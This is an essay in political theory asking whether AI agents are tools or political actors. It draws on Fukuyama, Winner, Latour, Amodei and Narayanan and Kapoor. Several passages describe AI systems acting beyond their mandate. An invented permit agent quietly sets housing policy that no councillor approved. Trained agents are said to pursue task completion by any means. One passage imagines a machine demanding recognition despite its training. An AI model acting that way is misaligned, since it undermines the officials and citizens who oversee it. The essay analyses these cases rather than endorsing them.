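# Political theory when AI systems act in politics and the economy

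## Tools, infrastructure and actors

Liberal democracy is a form of government in which equal citizens choose who governs them, and individual rights and law limit what the government may do. Writers from John Locke to John Rawls developed the theory behind it over more than three centuries. The theory is about human beings, and where machines appear in it, they are things that people own and use. Francis Fukuyama argued in 1989 that history ends in liberal democracy because no better form of government remains to be discovered, and his thesis is also about what human beings want from politics.

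Software that writes, negotiates and carries out long tasks raises the question of whether AI systems are only tools or also actors, which most of these writers had no reason to ask. If AI systems only extend what people can do, the theory can absorb them much as it absorbed the telegraph. But if some of them act in politics and the economy, choosing their own means as they go, a number of apparent truths about politics may turn out to hold only for politics among humans. Telling these cases apart requires clearly defined terms, since writers on AI use "tool", "agent" and "actor" in several senses and often shift between them.

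### What an agent is

An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of goals and adjusts them to what it observes, such as a person looking for work or a fox looking for food. Infrastructure, such as a road or a power grid, is equipment that shapes what people can do but doesn't pursue goals or make decisions. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) joined to software that lets it plan, remember, use tools and carry out tasks over time. Unlike the definition of an agent, this one describes how a system is built rather than how it behaves, so a product can be called an "AI agent" even if it doesn't select actions toward a goal in a given job.

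Computer scientists disagree about what counts as an AI agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes thermostats because it requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer a graded assessment to a yes-or-no test. They rate a system on autonomy (how far it acts without outside direction), efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of roles and tasks it can handle). A program that plays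 only Go therefore has a different profile from a driverless car.

Philosophers disagree more fundamentally about whether agency requires a mind. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports the range of positions. On what he calls the standard view, an agent must have mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these must cause its actions. Christian List requires only that an agent have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with the world based on both. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, set much stricter conditions. They hold that an agent must produce its own boundary, have norms that follow from its own conditions of survival, and actively regulate its interactions with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that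 large language models do not meet these conditions and so are not agents.

The behavioural definition falls at the undemanding end of this range. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a similar position, and their example is a robot that crosses a room successfully without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. An enactivist will reply that everything built on such a definition is metaphor. That may be so, but political theorists already speak of states as wanting and deciding things without first settling whether a state has an inner life, because they could not otherwise explain much of politics.

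A political actor is an agent whose own choices, and not only its existence, are needed to explain a political or economic outcome. The term does not imply consciousness, rights or membership in the demos, the set of members entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions. For example, a foreign government that meddles in an election is a political actor in that country without belonging to its demos. Membership in the demos does not require participation either, so a citizen who has never voted still belongs to it.

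### A road, a benefits rule and a permit office

Something can have political effects, select actions toward goals, or be answerable for what happens without doing all three, though people tend to conflate them. Being answerable means that others can demand reasons and impose consequences if the reasons are bad.

If a ring road separates a housing estate from the district where the jobs are, and no bus route crosses it, residents without a car cannot get to work. Over thirty years, that road may affect the city's income distribution more than any single council vote. But the road makes no choices and cannot be questioned, so residents who want to know why it runs where it does ask the planners or consult their files.

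Now take a program that decides claims for a housing benefit by fixed rules: income below a set level, twelve months of residence, at least one child. This looks more like an official, because what comes out is a decision about a named family. Yet the program contributes nothing of its own. Russell and Norvig's test, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) takes over from earlier work on the subject, is that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge and not on what it perceives and learns for itself. Anyone with the rules, the claimant's file and a pencil could reach the same result. If the program turns away a thousand families, the explanation runs back to the legislators who set the income level, or to a programmer who mistyped it. It is infrastructure, even if it sends letters. (A program that scores claimants with a statistical model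 fitted to old case files is harder to place. Nobody wrote its rule, so the pencil test fails in practice, but it also makes no plans and tries nothing a second time.)

The remaining case is invented. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) mentions more modest uses, such as agents that explain complicated policies to citizens or help with compliance. In the invented case, a city puts an AI agent in charge of building permits, with a one-line instruction to clear the backlog, apply the zoning code and avoid appeals. A developer wants to turn a warehouse into forty flats on six floors. The agent opens and completes the file, writing to request the missing fire survey, and looks up which earlier permits ended in court. It then offers approval within the week if the developer drops the top two floors. When the developer refuses, the agent asks for the removal of only one floor,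 plus bicycle parking, and issues the permit.

The zoning code allowed six floors and no official asked for five, so explaining why the building has five means citing the agent's choices as well as the offer, the refusal and the second offer. One building matters little politically. But suppose that, over a few years, the agent finds that permits in streets with an active residents' association tend to end in appeals, and it steers new housing toward streets where nobody appeals. The city then has a housing policy that no councillor proposed and no voter approved, and explaining that policy requires citing how the agent used its discretion. In that office the agent is a political actor. The same software would be infrastructure if it could only check whether each form is complete. Whether any system now in use has both the ability and the latitude to act politically is an empirical question.

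The city's choice to install the agent explains why there is an agent at that desk but leaves open what the agent decides, just as an official's appointment by a minister leaves open what she decides. This answers the objection that the city's choice explains everything. A deeper objection is that the agent is a program, so its code and inputs fix its outputs (give or take some randomness) just as surely as the rules fix the benefit decision. That may well be true, but the two programs have to be explained differently. The benefits program can be explained by a short set of rules that somebody wrote and meant, whereas the only complete account of the permit agent at that level is billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. The account that lets a councillor understand last year's permits, and guess at next year's, is in terms of goals and adjustments. Fourie reports that List defends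 talk of firms and states as agents on similar grounds, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what firms and states do. This argument does not show that the agent has a mind, and it would lose its force if someone found a shorter description of the agent's behaviour that left the goals out.

Fourie sets out the legal distinction between personhood and agency. Legal personhood is a status, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. A newborn has legal personhood but almost no legal agency. The permit agent is close to the reverse, since its choices settle what the developer may build, but it has no status under which a neighbour could sue it or a court could fine it. In law the permit is the city's act, so the city answers for it. Fourie argues that an entity's actions can have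 legal consequences even if it is not a moral agent, that is, one with intentions that can deserve blame. He doubts that any AI technology is a moral agent. He classes the idea of a single non-human legal agent as "controversial". This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the formal concept of legal personhood does not rule it out even for animals.

### Artifacts and actants

The idea that technology is more than passive equipment is much older than language models. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued against the view that technology is neutral and that everything depends on how it is used. His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he believed were meant to keep buses, and the poor and black New Yorkers who rode them, off the roads to the beach. Later scholars have disputed this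 history, but the general claim still holds. A device can establish a pattern of power, and its builders could have designed it differently. Winner added that some technologies are much less flexible. Atomic energy, for example, more or less requires industrial, scientific and military elites to supply and guard it.

In Winner's bridge example, a planner's choice explains who reaches the beach, if Winner had the history right. With atomic energy there may be no such choice, because handling the material safely requires a hierarchy. Neither the bridge nor the reactor chooses anything. Winner showed that things have political effects, and that designers who call them neutral are dodging a responsibility, without needing to claim that the things act.

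The French sociologist Bruno Latour held that anything that makes a difference to the course of another's action is an actor, including speed bumps, kettles and price tags. He called it an "actant" if one has not yet described what sort of thing it is. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, had held that material objects influence the speed and direction of social change, but that only the human milieu sets it in motion. Latour thought this was plainly wrong. He describes a car whose seat belt wraps itself around the driver when the door closes. Drivers previously had to be law-abiding, but engineers have now handed that task to a mechanism.

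Latour draws on Shirley Strum's field studies of baboons, which have little besides social skill to maintain their social order and must repair it every day. Human hierarchies last far longer, and he thinks this is because people tie them to things that last, such as walls, locks and written lists. On this view, a sociologist who explains durable power by "social forces" alone leaves out what makes it durable. Latour does not say that objects determine what people do or act in their place. Even so, Sayes, in *Actor–Network Theory and methodology*, judges the role of non-humans to be the most controversial part of the theory, and Lash (1999), in *Objects that Judge*, gives it a strongly political reading, presenting Latour as a spokesman for a "parliament of things" and for the rights of objects.

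A speed bump affects traffic just by being there. That makes it an actant in Latour's sense but not a political actor, because it has no goal and does nothing differently when the traffic changes. Latour would probably object to deciding in advance what counts as an actor, and he may be right for a sociologist tracing how a street became quiet. But citizens need to know what they can bargain with, threaten, mislead or persuade. They can do these things with an agent because it adjusts to what it observes, whereas they can only get someone to move a speed bump. A developer who studies the permit agent will learn which arguments work on it, and so will the residents' association if it has the time. Much of democratic politics consists of bargaining and persuasion, and a concept that covers the mayor, the permit agent and the kettle alike cannot distinguish the actors that respond to them from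 the objects that don't.

The political philosopher Mathias Risse, writing in the early 2020s, argued that AI is infrastructure and is political in the way a traffic system is. Roads and railways can bring people together or cut some of them off from decent work, and deliberate effort determines which. Democracies have always relied on equipment. Athenians used a slotted stone slab to pick officials by lot. The ballot papers that governments began to print in the nineteenth century made votes secret and therefore harder to buy, but they also made voting harder for people who could not read. Risse wants democracies to treat AI as part of this equipment and to build public digital spaces modeled on parks and libraries.

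The comparison is useful because it keeps attention on the people who design and pay for these systems. But Risse had specialised AI in mind, the kind that recognises faces or ranks news, and he thought engineers were nowhere near building anything more general. He raises the question of whether new intelligent entities should take part in governing, but leaves it for later. So one can accept everything he says about specialised systems and still think it doesn't cover the permit agent, which, unlike a ring road, offers residents a deal.

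Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject the comparison of AI to infrastructure. They think regulators have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or a utility, and they propose to count some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor beside people, states and enterprises. They count something as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily avoid it. Markets fail this test, in their view, because a market is the sum of what many participants do and has no bounded operations of its own. But the fixed-rule benefits program passes, because claimants arrange their affairs around it, its letters are decisions, and they cannot get the benefits elsewhere. The test shows how much power is exercised through a system, which is useful to a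 regulator, but not whether the source of a decision is the system or the legislature. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues deliberately set aside questions about intention, so this is more a difference in the question they address than an error.

### What the theory takes for granted about people

Liberal-democratic theorists rely on several premises that they seldom spell out. One is that rulers need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and follow the rules, and that a government that loses too many of them cannot govern. Another is that people are roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes observed in the seventeenth century that even the strongest man has to sleep, and that the weakest can kill him then, which gives everyone some reason to accept common rules. Both premises are already a little weaker in the permit office. The city no longer depends on clerks who might refuse an improper order,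 and a developer who can afford a hundred AI agents to negotiate with the city's is not roughly equal in power to the family next door.

Theorists also assume that a state can count its people. "One person, one vote" makes sense because a person takes years to raise and cannot be copied. They also assume that people form their opinions together, by talking, reading and arguing with others who will live under the same laws. Until now, if the city invited comments on the warehouse and received ten thousand well-written objections, it could safely infer that many residents were upset.

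They also assume, as much of public law does, that someone answers for each decision. As Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, the American doctrines of due process, equal protection and nondelegation (the limit on lawmakers handing their powers to others) presuppose human decision-makers, and the standards in administrative law for giving reasons and for court review still assume a human official. If a neighbour asks why the warehouse got five floors instead of four, she can appeal to the city. The city will send an official to the hearing who can defend or withdraw the permit but who did not make the second offer.

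## How the end-of-history argument works and what it assumes about technology

Fukuyama set out his thesis that history ends in liberal democracy in *The End of History?* (1989), an essay in *The National Interest*, and developed it in the book *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). In a 2026 podcast, he and the political scientist Yascha Mounk agreed that the words "history" and "end" in the title are both misleading. By "history" Fukuyama means roughly what people now call modernisation or development, and by "end" he means the point it is heading for. He never meant that wars, coups and elections would stop. One of his examples is that almost everyone once accepted that kings should rule, and hardly anyone does today. He thinks such changes run in one direction.

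Fukuyama grants that liberal democracies have many faults, but he attributes them to applying liberty and equality incompletely. He thinks monarchy, fascism and communism failed because their own principles were flawed.

### From science to equal citizenship

The argument runs as follows.

1. Scientific knowledge accumulates. Fukuyama regards natural science as the one important social activity that everybody agrees is cumulative, so it can give history a direction.
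2. War spreads science and the technology that comes from it. Better weapons win wars, and a state that wants to stay independent has to modernise whether its rulers like it or not.
3. Economic growth makes modernising societies alike. They need a central state, cities, universal schooling, and jobs that go to people for their skills and not their clan. To get past the level of industry that Europe had reached in the 1950s they also need markets, because central planners cope badly with an economy that runs on information and invention.
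4. None of this makes a country democratic. Bismarck's Germany, Meiji Japan and Singapore all combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian rule, while democracy took hold in the United States before the country industrialised.
5. People want more than wealth. They believe that they have a certain worth, and they get angry when others treat them as worth less. Plato called the part of the soul responsible for this *thymos*, and Fukuyama calls what it seeks recognition. Schooling and rising incomes bring the demand into the open.
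6. A society of masters and slaves satisfies nobody's demand. The slave gets no recognition at all, and the master gets it only from people he regards as less than human.
7. Equal citizenship does satisfy it. Citizens recognise each other's dignity, and the state recognises it by granting them rights. After that, nothing remains to push people toward a different form of government.

In Fukuyama's end-of-history argument, two forces drive history. One is natural science, which works through war and economic growth, and the other is the demand for recognition. The Australian podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, compares them to the stages of a rocket, because growth often comes first and carries a society to the point where the demand for recognition can take over. Fukuyama needs both forces because, he writes, people with only desires and the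 ability to calculate would be content to live in Franco's Spain or in Brazil under military rule.

In this argument, technology matters at nearly every step before recognition comes in. It helps decide who wins wars, limits what an economy can produce and creates the need for schools. But however powerful it gets, it has no aims of its own and only serves people's aims, such as those of rulers who want weapons and consumers who want goods. Nor is it a party to the struggle for recognition, even when a musket settles a fight over prestige.

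Fukuyama took the part of his argument about recognition from Alexandre Kojève's reading of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Hegel had imagined history starting with a fight between two people who each want the other's acknowledgement, rather than food or land. The one who gives in to the fear of death becomes the slave. Kojève, a Russian émigré in Paris, considered this fight central to all later history. Karl Marx, who also learned from Hegel, thought that material interests and the means of producing wealth drive history, but Kojève objected that only a human being will die for a flag. In his view, poverty alone did not explain the French Revolution. Commoners also rebelled because the monarchy did not recognise them as human beings, and an aristocrat could treat a peasant like a horse or a farm implement.

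According to Prospect, a British magazine that interviewed Fukuyama in 2026, Kojève claimed somewhat playfully that history ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia. He knew that wars had continued since then, but he meant that nobody would come up with a better principle than equal freedom and equal dignity.

Fukuyama was less sure than Kojève that equal recognition satisfies people completely. Critics on the left say that capitalism leaves the poor invisible to their fellow citizens, whatever rights they have. Fukuyama took Friedrich Nietzsche's criticism more seriously. Nietzsche feared that democracy would produce a "last man", who is comfortable and good at satisfying small wants but has no wish to excel at anything. Some people want to be better than others, and Fukuyama thought that this ambition, or boredom, might turn them against liberal democracy.

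### Why technology keeps history open

Fukuyama has held since at least 1999 that history cannot end as long as natural science has no end, a line Walker quotes in his notes. In the long interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker asked whether he meant only technologies that alter human nature, such as genetic engineering, and Fukuyama said he meant all technologies. Large-scale industry concentrated power in the nineteenth century and strengthened central government. People expected the internet to spread power by spreading information, and in his view it did so too well, destroying the stock of facts that citizens used to share.

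This is hard to reconcile with the book, where Fukuyama repeats that nobody could improve on the ideal of liberal democracy. If every technology can lead to new political forms, that claim can only be conditional. Liberal democracy would be the best regime for beings with human needs, as long as technology leaves equal citizenship workable. Technology could undermine that conclusion by changing human beings or by making equal citizenship unworkable. Fukuyama wrote a separate book about the first possibility but has said much less about the second, which is where AI agents mostly belong.

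Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) is mainly about genetic engineering. He argues that liberal democracy is the best regime because it suits human nature, so altering human nature reopens the question of which regime is best. He also bases rights on human nature. He doesn't want to base them on religion, because people cannot agree about it, or on law and custom alone, because these differ from one society to the next.

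Fukuyama uses "Factor X" to name what all people share, which is what remains when a person's race, sex, culture, talents and wealth are set aside. He refuses to reduce it to reason, language, emotion, moral choice or consciousness, because it consists of all of these combined in a whole human being. The argument is somewhat circular, since he infers from the modern demand for equal dignity that people must share some such quality, and then uses that quality to justify the demand. He could answer that the genetic endowment behind Factor X is a fact about the species, whether or not anyone demands equal dignity.

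Fukuyama worries most that the line between human and non-human could become a continuum. Following Nietzsche, he warns that people would then start to rank one another along it too. He told Walker that a deliberately bred caste of slaves is unlikely, and that elites who make their own families genetically different are a more likely danger. He would find even Neanderthals a hard case. They would deserve protection from cruelty, but he isn't sure they should vote, since children don't. He said liberal democracy would obviously fit less well in a world with several grades of human being, because liberalism and democracy both start from human equality.

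In the book's short discussion of AI, Fukuyama expected machines to come very close to human intelligence, but he could not see how they would acquire emotions. He thought emotions were at least as important to human dignity as reason, because people's goals, wants and values come from them. That may be right about people, but it leaves him without a category for something that pursues goals and feels nothing. The permit agent, for instance, would get its lower building whether or not it felt anything.

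### What Fukuyama says about AI now

Fukuyama still doubted machine feeling at the time of the interview. He called the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, ridiculous, since by that standard chatbots are already artificial human beings. He borrowed an example from the writer Robert Wright. An engineer can build a robot that pulls its hand out of a flame when a sensor gets too hot, without the robot needing to feel pain. Programmers could likewise make a machine act angry without it feeling anger. Fukuyama left open whether a machine could feel something, admitting that he had no idea how anyone would find out.

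Walker also asked which political order would suit a society of AI systems without thymos, and suggested market-oriented authoritarianism. Fukuyama talked instead about technology billionaires who think the clever should rule, and when Walker pressed him, he said a society of such AI systems would never exist. But his own book contains an answer. If only pride makes people reject Franco's Spain, beings without pride have no reason to reject it. They would be indifferent to what Fukuyama thinks makes democracy worth having, but not hostile to democracy itself.

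A society of people and AI systems together is more realistic, but he declined to predict its politics. Doing so would be like expecting Thomas Edison to foresee every use of electricity. He did expect the change to be large and fast, and thought social institutions would lag further behind it than they had behind earlier technologies.

Fukuyama thinks the big issue is power, particularly whether people will let machines make life-and-death decisions for other people, and he suspects they will. He has been interested in delegation since the 1990s and published an essay on it in 2025. He holds that more capable human officials should have more discretion, so economists at the US Federal Reserve can have a lot of it, while airport security screeners need simple rules. A capable machine would seem to qualify for discretion too, unless capacity includes something besides skill. Fukuyama thinks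 it does in politics, because the best leaders draw on their own experience to understand other people.

According to Prospect, Fukuyama's 2026 memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, raises a different worry. Fukuyama, who builds his own computers, imagines a cascade of failures among people who can't read a paper map when their navigation system goes down. They would be a new kind of last man, whose comfort depends on machines he can't repair. Fukuyama also told the magazine that the end of history may be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which a generation that has never lived under a dictatorship forgets why liberalism matters, tries something else, finds out how bad it is and comes back. The New Republic's review of the memoir is harsher, and treats the book as evidence that the liberal model itself is exhausted.

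A cycle of leaving and returning to liberal democracy would not necessarily refute the end-of-history thesis. *The End of History Revisited* (Mounk, 2020) points out that Fukuyama had long ago compared democracy's setbacks to business cycles, which are compatible with long-term growth. But the comparison only works if people can return to liberal democracy after an alternative fails, which depends on how easily they can remove the government that ran it.

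### States that need fewer people

Military competition would push states to adopt AI much as it pushed them to adopt earlier technologies. The argument about growth is harder to apply to AI. In Fukuyama's account, a modern economy needs universal schooling, and schooling brings out the demand for recognition. If a government could get most of its engineering, accounting and policing from AI agents, it would still have to keep up with its rivals, but it could do so while letting its schools decay.

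Part of this is compatible with Fukuyama's argument. He never claimed that growth produces democracy, and some evidence supports him. Mounk reports that the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that the richest dictatorships were the most stable. Wealth did help existing democracies survive, and none had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above Argentina's 1975 level. But their data come from economies in which people did the work, so wealth may not protect democracies in economies where people don't.

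Fukuyama also thinks that schooling brings out a demand for recognition that is already part of human nature, rather than creating it. Educated people will not lose their pride because the government no longer needs their skills, but their demand may no longer have any effect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. An autocrat with AI agents and armed drones could get past those limits, and a population that the economy doesn't need would also have lost its economic leverage. People might then want equal citizenship as much as ever while states prospered without granting it.

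AI could also weaken Fukuyama's case for markets, which rests on the failures of central planning. He assigns his students Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which argues that nearly all useful economic information is local and never reaches a planner. Software agents in every shop and warehouse could collect much of this information, but a planner might not use it well, and people would still have reasons to hide things from the agents. This part of Fukuyama's argument is weaker than it was in 1992, but no country has shown it to be wrong.

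### Recognition from machines and for machines

In Hegel's story, the master wins the fight, but only the slave is left to admire him, and the slave's admiration doesn't count because the master doesn't respect him. On this reasoning, recognition is worth something only if it comes from someone who could have withheld it and whose own worth one acknowledges. A chatbot that a company has tuned to please its customers meets neither condition. Its praise is worth even less than the slave's, since the slave could at least have chosen to die rather than submit.

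People may not follow this reasoning. Fukuyama himself thinks video games already give ambition an outlet in worlds where nothing is at stake, and Amodei notes that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI system than with a therapist. If imitation recognition satisfies enough people, a government could supply it cheaply and never hold an election. Fukuyama came close to this idea in 2002, when he described future rulers who restore hierarchy while giving the masses the "little poisons" they demand, a phrase from Nietzsche. This is a serious difficulty for his thesis, which defended equal citizenship on the grounds that nothing less would satisfy people's desire for recognition.

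The state has always recognized its citizens through forms and officials. When a program with fixed rules grants someone a housing benefit, the recognition still comes from the legislators. If an AI agent has discretion over the claim, the claimant may get a fair answer even though no person considered her case. Fukuyama thinks that people want governments to treat them as adults. An AI agent's decision might meet that standard if the claimant could appeal it to a person with the power to change it, and it is hard to see how it could otherwise.

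Work is another source of recognition, and here Fukuyama and Amodei disagree. Fukuyama told Walker that a universal basic income will never take off, because people are proud of doing something useful and see their salary as a sign that others value what they do. He also doesn't believe that work will run out, since human desires have no limit. As Walker pointed out, this means there will always be more to do, but not that anyone will pay a person to do it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is less troubled by the loss of meaning, because most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and because he thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships. If Fukuyama is right about pride, AI systems could deprive people of recognition without taking away any of their rights.

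Machines might also ask for recognition themselves. Walker suggested that it may not matter politically whether they feel anything. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that one of the company's models was conscious. If millions of people came to believe the same, AI systems might obtain political rights by being persuasive. Fukuyama answered Walker only with "maybe".

Hegel's story suggests a reason to doubt that AI systems want recognition. In it, people prove that they want recognition by risking their lives for it, and a program that its owner can restart from a copy has little to risk. A chatbot's plea for respect may also just imitate the human writing it was trained on. Aristocrats were no doubt just as sure that peasants had no claim on them, but the peasants kept making demands that their masters had good reason to discourage. A machine that kept demanding respect despite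 being trained not to would be harder to dismiss.

### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that Fukuyama's dream might come true. He saw no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, and he noted that it will probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. Democracies would therefore have to work to prevail. He wanted them to form a coalition, secure their chip supply, delay their adversaries' access to chips and build powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would share some of the benefits with countries that supported it, until its opponents found it better to stop competing with democracies. The result could be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand.

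In Fukuyama's account, liberal democracy wins because people come to want it, and military strength explains only why states modernise. Amodei's coalition wins through strength and bargaining, and a government that accepts democracy in exchange for medicine and growth has not shown that equal recognition satisfies anyone. Amodei also gives reasons that depend on what people want. He argues that people with better health and education tend to be less drawn to authoritarian leaders, and that an AI adviser no dictator could censor might teach dissidents the methods of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He calls these ideas vague and is less sure of them than of his hopes for medicine. His plan also requires democracies to scale up AI quickly, and scaling up AI is his company's business.

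In 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to lead, but he wrote far more than before about what could go wrong even if they did. AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could bypass the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. A balance of power between blocs would not solve the problem, since each could still repress its own population. He also counted AI companies among the possible threats.

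Amodei still hopes that people will find autocracy unacceptable once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. The comparison is not very reassuring. By Fukuyama's logic, a state that kept its feudal institutions would have lost ground to rivals that modernised. But Amodei fears that autocracy with AI would work, and its subjects could find it unacceptable for generations without being able to do anything about it.

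### The lack of a better alternative

Defenders can concede all of this and keep the thesis. In the talk *Liberalism in the Age of AI*, Kanev (2025), a philosopher at Sofia University, reads it as the normative claim that, given human nature, liberal democracy is the best political order in principle. The rise of illiberal regimes doesn't refute that claim, and the success of an autocracy that ran on AI wouldn't either. But on this reading, the thesis no longer predicts where history is going. Kanev thinks Fukuyama has largely accepted this. In his later work, Fukuyama treats liberal democracy as a moral necessity rather than a historical one, and he defends it mostly on practical grounds, as the only order that combines a modern state, the rule of law and democratic accountability.

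Kanev himself worries about the speed of technological change. Liberal societies learn by trial and error, as scientists do, and this works only as long as they can survive their errors. They may not survive some errors with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI. These technologies also make society harder for voters to understand, and people who no longer feel at home in it may turn to leaders who promise order. He hopes that AI will strengthen collective intelligence enough to make up for this, but he doesn't explain how.

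Mounk defends the thesis on more empirical grounds, arguing that no other political system can credibly claim to match liberal democracy's appeal. He says the thesis would need serious revision if citizens of established democracies stopped caring whether they lived in one, or if a new kind of regime met its people's longing for recognition equally well. He and Roberto Stefan Foa have found signs of indifference in established democracies, where younger citizens attach less importance to democracy than their elders do and people of all ages have grown more open to authoritarian alternatives.

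AI would make it harder to tell whether an autocracy satisfies its people. Amodei describes a personal AI agent that uses what it learns about someone over years to shape all of her opinions. If a government ran such agents, its subjects might sincerely say they were content, and Mounk could not tell from a survey whether the regime had met their longing for recognition or only taught them to say so.

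Fukuyama gave Walker a simpler test. If China were the leading power in fifty years and everybody wanted to emulate it, he would count that against the thesis. He added that the world is halfway to that point, partly because democracies have produced such poor results.

So far nobody has described a regime that would do better by these standards. Fukuyama doubts that even a superintelligent machine could describe one, at least at the first attempt, because political judgement depends on local context, and he thinks that political orders come about through trial and error. But if nobody works out political orders in advance, the fact that nobody has described a better one is poor evidence that none will come. The rivals that liberal democracy has outlasted, such as hereditary monarchy, fascism and communism, were also ways for people to rule other people. Their failure is good evidence about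 how people want other people to govern them, but much weaker evidence about governments in which AI agents make some of the decisions.

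## Do today's AI systems act, or are they only used?

Whether AI agents could make a government's decisions depends on how literally one takes the word "make". The permit agent that bargained a developer down to five floors is invented. Several well-known scholars think that real AI systems affect politics only as equipment does, and that fluent text has misled people who call them actors. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks nearly the opposite. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have since given both sides much better evidence.

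### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 and have been expanding it into a book. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as if it were another species.

Much of their argument is about speed. They distinguish the invention of a method, such as the language model, from innovation, which turns it into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. American factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their plants. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and warns that a model's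 test results don't show whether a product is useful. He and Kapoor expect the big economic effects to take decades. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, because people there demand evidence before they rely on a new tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can stay in control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which people decide when they give it access to accounts, money or machines. The means of control are mostly familiar, such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic shut-offs. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what it does. In reply to the old worry about a machine that carries out an instruction to a disastrous extreme, they argue that a system that kept misreading its instructions would already have failed at smaller jobs, so no sensible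 firm would give it important work.

On this view, the permit agent is more like the ring road than it seems. The city can read its letters, narrow its permissions and switch it off, so whatever it does within those limits is the city's policy or negligence. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI governance, points out that if AI is a normal technology, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations, and that otherwise it may need entirely new institutions.

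How quickly AI spreads and whether it acts are separate questions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it spreads slowly, ministries will have few AI agents with real discretion for a long time, but it doesn't follow that those few will only be equipment. This is a better reply to their essay than *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may explain why people read the essay, but it doesn't address the argument.

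### Models as markets and bureaucracies

By contrast, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in the journal *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, which people use to draw on what other people have learned. They think it is a mistake to see these models mainly as intelligent agents.

Such technologies are old. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, as Hayek pointed out. A bureaucracy condenses citizens' lives into categories that officials can work with. Print and libraries let people learn from those who have died. All of these leave things out, and all have changed who holds power. A large model condenses a huge amount of human writing and images, and on this account someone who asks it a question is indirectly consulting the people who produced them.

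This view explains a good deal, including why a chatbot's complaint about being lonely sounds human, because people wrote the complaints it draws on. It also raises political questions that matter even if AI systems aren't agents, such as who owns the model, whose writing it was trained on, and what happens to public debate when everybody consults the same summary.

The comparison with bureaucracies is a little awkward, though, because political theorists often treat them as actors, as they do corporations and states. A tax office has aims and pursues them even when some of its staff don't care about them. A market has no aims, so it is the better comparison for anyone who wants to deny that a model acts.

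A more serious problem is that Farrell and his colleagues wrote about models rather than AI agents. Developers reward agents in training for completing tasks, which can give the agents a tendency to do whatever gets the task done. A summary of human writing has no such tendency, so the comparison to a library does not fit very well once a system has been trained this way and connected to the internet.

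### Harari's claim and the argument from goals

Harari argued in his 2024 book *Nexus* that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. People have to choose which books a printing press prints and where a bomb falls. Older information networks also needed a person at every link, since a document can do nothing until someone reads it, but computers can now pass information to each other and act on it without a person involved. One of his main examples is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. Managers wanted users to spend more time on the site, and the company's algorithms learned that outrage had this effect and spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Harari counts this as a decision by the algorithms, because the managers had chosen only the aim.

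He infers agency from decisions rather quickly. The benefits program with fixed rules also issues decisions, but legislators made all of them in advance. Facebook's algorithms are harder to classify, because nobody wrote a rule favouring hatred. Still, they ranked posts by the response they predicted and had no plan to inflame anyone.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a more careful argument decades earlier. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or from what would be sensible given its goals and information. With a good chess program, only the last method is practical. Even its programmer can't work through the code quickly enough to predict the next move, but any chess player can see that the program will try to save its queen. The method also works for a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at twenty degrees, but it adds nothing there because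 a description of the switch gives the same predictions.

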